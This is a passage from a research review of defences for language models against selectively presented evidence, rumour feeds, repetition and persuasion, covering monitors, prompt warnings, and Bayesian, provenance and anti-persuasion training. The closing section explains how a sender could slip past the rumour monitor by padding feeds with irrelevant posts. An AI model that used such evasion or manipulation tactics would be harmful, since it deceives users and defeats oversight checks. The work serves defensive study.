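salience = (g + a − u) / (n/2, rounded up), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The alarm goes off if salience is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the rumoured claim. In a feed of seven posts, two suggestive ones are enough. The model still receives the whole feed, along with a warning that the posts are truthful but none of them establishes the claim. The warning includes an instruction to answer "uncertain" rather than "true" if only suggestive posts support the claim.

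The monitor raised an alarm for 144 of 158 attack feeds (91.1%) and for 7 of 158 chronological feeds (4.4%). The second figure makes the monitor look better than it is, because the chronological feeds were random non-rumour posts about the same event, few of which had any bearing on the rumour. Their average salience was 0.09, against 0.90 for the attack feeds. The results therefore show only that the monitor can distinguish feeds that push a claim from feeds that don't, which is the easier part of its task.

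It is harder to tell feeds that push a false claim from feeds that push a true one. Hu and colleagues used the same procedure to build 80 feeds for true claims, with an average salience of 0.89. Only 31 of these (38.8%) had a grounding post. The paper doesn't give the alarm rate for this group, but its other figures put the rate between 40% and 61%. The upper limit assumes that all 49 feeds without a grounding post set off the alarm. The lower limit is 32 feeds, because an average salience of 0.89 allows at most 17 feeds below the salience threshold. The rate is probably near the top of this range, since only 4 of the 148 attack feeds without a grounding post did not set off the alarm.

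Hu and colleagues tested the warning on four open-weight models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. The warning raised accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points when the feeds used real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when they used fictional ones. But 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, so a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66.4%. The warned models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% with fictional names, and each scored lower with real names. A model that scored 76.8% without accepting any rumours would have accepted only 31% of the true claims. Much of the gain may therefore come from a greater tendency to reject any claim.

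Only the models with the monitor could answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false", and "uncertain" counted as correct for every rumour. Many of the rumours were unverified, so "uncertain" was often the best answer, and some models might have chosen it even without a warning from the monitor. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of the monitor and the extra answer.

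The single-post rule works poorly whenever evidence is cumulative. Even eight signs that a box holds a diamond would set off the alarm, because no single sign establishes that the diamond is there. Hu and colleagues give the example of a plane's rapid descent, which a reader can infer only by comparing two altitude readings. They propose a version that checks whether several posts jointly establish a claim. The current version needs a classifier call for every post, and someone has to specify which claim to check.

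### Warnings and instructions in the prompt

A warning in the prompt is an easy defence to add. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested one on seven open-weight models. The models read 45 short texts about remote work, most of them chosen to favour one side, and then made six company decisions, such as whether to invest in offices. In one condition, the prompt warned that an untrusted ranker might have overrepresented one viewpoint and told the models to assess the claims on their merits. The warning did not reliably reduce the influence of the selection (p = .281).

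The wording may partly explain the failure. A selective sender's claims may all have merit, and the receiver still has to allow for the claims it hasn't seen. Enke halved people's neglect of missing numbers with a one-line reminder that referred directly to those numbers. The decisions in Usman's study also had no correct answer, so the study can show whether a model's decision shifted but not whether it shifted too far.

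Usman mainly proposes testing which models need protection. An operator shows a model five texts favouring one side and, separately, five favouring the other, then measures how much its decisions differ. Among 18 combinations of model and decision, this short test flagged 9 of the 13 that shifted substantially with longer feeds, and none of the other five. Three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 showed no statistically significant shift on any decision with the longer feeds, so using a stronger model may sometimes be the simplest defence.

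Blunt instructions can make models less accurate. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source, a common remedy for double counting. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly and discarded good evidence. Their mean squared error rose by 0.044, enough to put an almost perfect answer off by about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made GPT-6 Luna more accurate. It made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

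Shao and colleagues also tried a note explaining that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. With this note, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed within 0.001 of the exact answer in at least 2,970 of 2,976 problems. The note did not harm either model's performance, but its average benefit across the four models was tiny.

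*Trusting the Tool* (2026) measured the same trade-off in models that look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. The models tended to check notes that warned of a flaw but trust reassuring ones. Removing the reassuring notes stopped them from misleading the models, but when those notes were true and relevant, it lowered recall (the share of real flaws found) by 10 percentage points. Having the models commit to a verdict before seeing the notes made true notes more useful, but raised accuracy by only 5 points when the reassurance was false. A true but one-sided note would be even harder to guard against, because checking it against the code would confirm it.

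Asking a model how confident it is can also backfire. In the four-turn persuasion study described earlier, it made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. Huang and colleagues had expected it to make them more resistant, as it does with people.

### Shuffling the evidence and looking for the other side

A receiver can stop a sender from gaining an advantage through the order of the evidence by reading it in several random orders and averaging its answers. This method would help models with a large order effect, such as Qwen3.5-27B. Using ten orders takes ten times as much compute as using one, and if the evidence is undated, shuffling removes any information its sequence conveyed. The method does not counter omission, because every shuffle contains the same items.

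Usman's control experiment compares the effect of selecting posts with that of ordering them. Llama 3.2-3B read 50 posts and chose an office-based, hybrid or remote policy, scored 0, 1 and 2. Changing which posts it read moved its average score by 0.68, while rearranging the same 50 posts moved it by 0.06, which could be chance. In the rumour attack, too, ordering the posts seems to have mattered less than choosing and rewording them. Averaging the model's answers over different post orders would have removed little of the effect in either case.

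Supplying the missing side worked better in Usman's experiment. When 40 posts favoured the office and 10 were neutral, Llama chose a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 runs. When 20 posts favoured each side, it chose remote work in all 50 runs, the same result as when the posts favoured remote work. But presenting equal numbers is fair only if the full evidence is evenly divided, and it wasn't in the case of the diamond buyer, who heard four signs from each side.

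An agent that searches the web has to find opposing evidence itself. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes two defences for agents that search the web and write reports. One prompts the agent to treat whatever it finds as unverified until a primary source or reliable independent evidence supports it. The other has a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, using the same search results as the first, including the misleading documents planted there. Both target claims that are wrong or poorly supported. If the evidence were true but selectively presented, these checks would mostly find support for it, because each claim would be accurate. To find what a sender left out, an agent has to start from the report's conclusion and look for reasons to doubt it.

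A model that finds evidence on both sides of a claim may still report only one side. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave language models claims together with evidence for and against, and let them answer "conflicting". Xu instructed them not to reduce a conflict to one side and included three examples of the right label in the prompt. Four recent models still picked a side in 21.3% to 48.0% of 150 mixed cases, and a panel of three models did so in 18.7%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

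Xu asked each model, in a fresh conversation, only whether the evidence was two-sided. Two models answered reliably enough for their results to be used, and they recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong. The models could therefore detect the opposing evidence, but it often didn't affect their verdicts. Having models break a claim into parts reduced the error, but partly by making them call one-sided evidence conflicting. The exact rates are uncertain because the labels come from an existing dataset and Xu did not finish an independent check of them.

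### Training models to follow Bayes' rule

Atwell and colleagues tried to train deference out of a model by rewarding consistency with the posterior implied by the model's own estimates, the same standard they used in their normative measure. BayesSFT trains the model on the 600 cases in which its stated answer came closest to that posterior, and teaches it to give the same answer whether or not the prompt includes an opinion. BayesDPO shows the model two candidate answers and rewards it for preferring the more consistent one. Neither method requires data on actual outcomes.

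They trained only Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest and most deferential model in their main results. The table shows, in log-odds, how far an opinion moved the model's answers. "Single answers" come from asking once, and "repeated answers" from asking five times with some randomness.

| Model | Stranger's opinion | Extra if it is the user's | User's opinion, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, single answers | −0.04 | +1.16 | +1.16 |
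| BayesSFT, single answers | +0.66 | +0.12 | +0.78 |
| BayesDPO, single answers | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.70 |
| Original, repeated answers | +0.17 | +0.35 | +0.51 |
| BayesSFT, repeated answers | +0.56 | +0.22 | +0.77 |
| BayesDPO, repeated answers | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.34 |

BayesSFT nearly removed the user's special influence in single answers, but mostly by making the model defer to strangers as well. In repeated answers, the user's total influence went up. BayesDPO reduced it in both single and repeated answers. Both kinds of training brought the model's answers closer to the posteriors its own estimates implied.

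Consistency does not protect against selective presentation. The naive diamond buyer who arrives at 0.84 is consistent with his own estimates, but those estimates ignore how the arguer chose the signs. Training him to be consistent would not correct this mistake and might make him more confident in it.

"Bayesian teaching" trains a language model on the predictions of a separate ideal Bayesian reasoner. According to Atwell and colleagues, Qiu and co-authors trained models this way, and the benefit appeared to carry over to tasks outside the training. A method like this could teach selection-aware updating, because the ideal reasoner could be given the arguer's rule for selecting evidence and would then answer 0.31 or 0.60, depending on the case. If the reasoner instead treated each sign as a random draw, the model would learn to answer 0.84.

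### Training models to trace reports to their origin

Repetition is easier to train against, because a researcher can calculate the right answer exactly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, wrote sets of short cases that differ only in where the reports come from. One version has a single observation. Another adds several reports that merely pass it on, and a third adds a new observation. The prompt gives each source's track record and states which report derives from which. The training penalty has four parts:

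total = wrong answers + 4 × movement after a mere relay + 2 × wrong-sized movement after new evidence + movement after reordering.

Many defences lack the third part. A model that learned to ignore everything would do well on the second and fourth parts and badly on the third.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, and compared them with copies trained only to give the right answers. After eight relays of one observation, the comparison copy of Qwen3-4B had drifted by 1.01 in log-odds, enough to move a probability of 50% to 73%. With the full method, the drift was 0.09, enough to move it to 52%. Errors in responding to new evidence fell by 41% for Qwen3-4B and 44% for Phi-4-mini.

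One control tested whether the models had learned to tell real evidence from empty evidence or had just become less responsive to all evidence. The same author reported the same result, in one version as a relay and in another as a fresh measurement. The comparison copy of Qwen3-4B responded to this difference at about 3% of the correct strength, and the fully trained model at 78%. For Phi-4-mini the figures were 7% and 77%. This is the clearest evidence in any of these trials that training can make a model ignore empty evidence while still responding to real evidence.

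In a single training run without the fourth part of the penalty, which covers order, Qwen3-4B's answers depended slightly more on order (a gap of 0.043 instead of 0.036) but drifted less after eight relays (0.075 instead of 0.096). The full method made individual answers slightly less accurate on average, mostly when the priors and track records were unlike those in training. It also trained on 13 versions of each case, while the comparison used seven, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples.

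The main limitation is that the prompt always correctly states where each report came from. A sender who rewrites one story five times will not supply that information, and the researchers treat finding it as a separate problem. The method also does not address omission, because an unreported fact has no origin to trace.

### Training models to resist persuasion

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of its own failures. In the four-turn persuasion study, Huang and colleagues collected cases in which a model gave up an initially correct answer. They trained each of six models on 400 of these cases, teaching it to name the persuader's tactics and keep its answer. For comparison, they tried a prompt telling the model to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows how often persuasion failed to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

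| Model | No defence | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning barely helped the two Llama models, and for GPT-4o-mini the prompt achieved nearly as much using almost no resources. The comparison between models is not quite fair, because the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the others with a less resource-intensive method. The protection could also be fragile. When the researchers asked for a confidence score with each answer, the fine-tuned Mistral's rate fell to 51.2%.

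The more serious problem is that the models may have learned to resist all persuasion. The persuader was wrong in every training case, so a model that never changed its mind would score 100%. The persuaders used logical arguments, appeals to credibility and statistics as well as repetition and emotion, and a model trained to treat all of these as tactics may dismiss sound arguments along with bad ones. Huang and colleagues checked that the trained models still knew the answers, and the models scored between 79% and 99%, but this check came before any persuasion. The main results include no test in which the model starts out wrong and the other party offers true evidence.

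Ma and colleagues showed that training a model to resist pressure can make it less likely to accept justified corrections, but doesn't always. A developer who measures only resistance can't tell whether this has happened.

### Senders who know about the defence

No sender saw the defence and changed tactics in the trials of Grounded Monitor, the warning about the ranker, the Bayesian and provenance training, or the persuasion fine-tuning. The senders worked from fixed scripts or produced their material without knowing what the receiver would do with it. These results therefore show how a defence handles attacks that were not adapted to it. Senders improve with practice against a receiver. In Cheng and You's game, for example, training nearly doubled one weak sender's gain over three messages.

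Under Grounded Monitor's published rule, the alarm depends on the share of suggestive posts in the feed, so an adapting sender could avoid setting it off just by adding true posts about something else. Seven suggestive posts alone set it off, but seven among 22 irrelevant ones give a salience of 7/15, or 0.47, just under the threshold. In an ordinary feed, other people would supply irrelevant posts anyway, so the alarm might not go off even without an adapting sender.

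Padding could hide the attack from the monitor but also make it less persuasive. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini accepted rumours most often from feeds of intermediate length and less often from the longest, though the feeds also differed in content. A sender with access to the monitor could try different amounts of padding and keep a feed that both avoided detection and persuaded the model.
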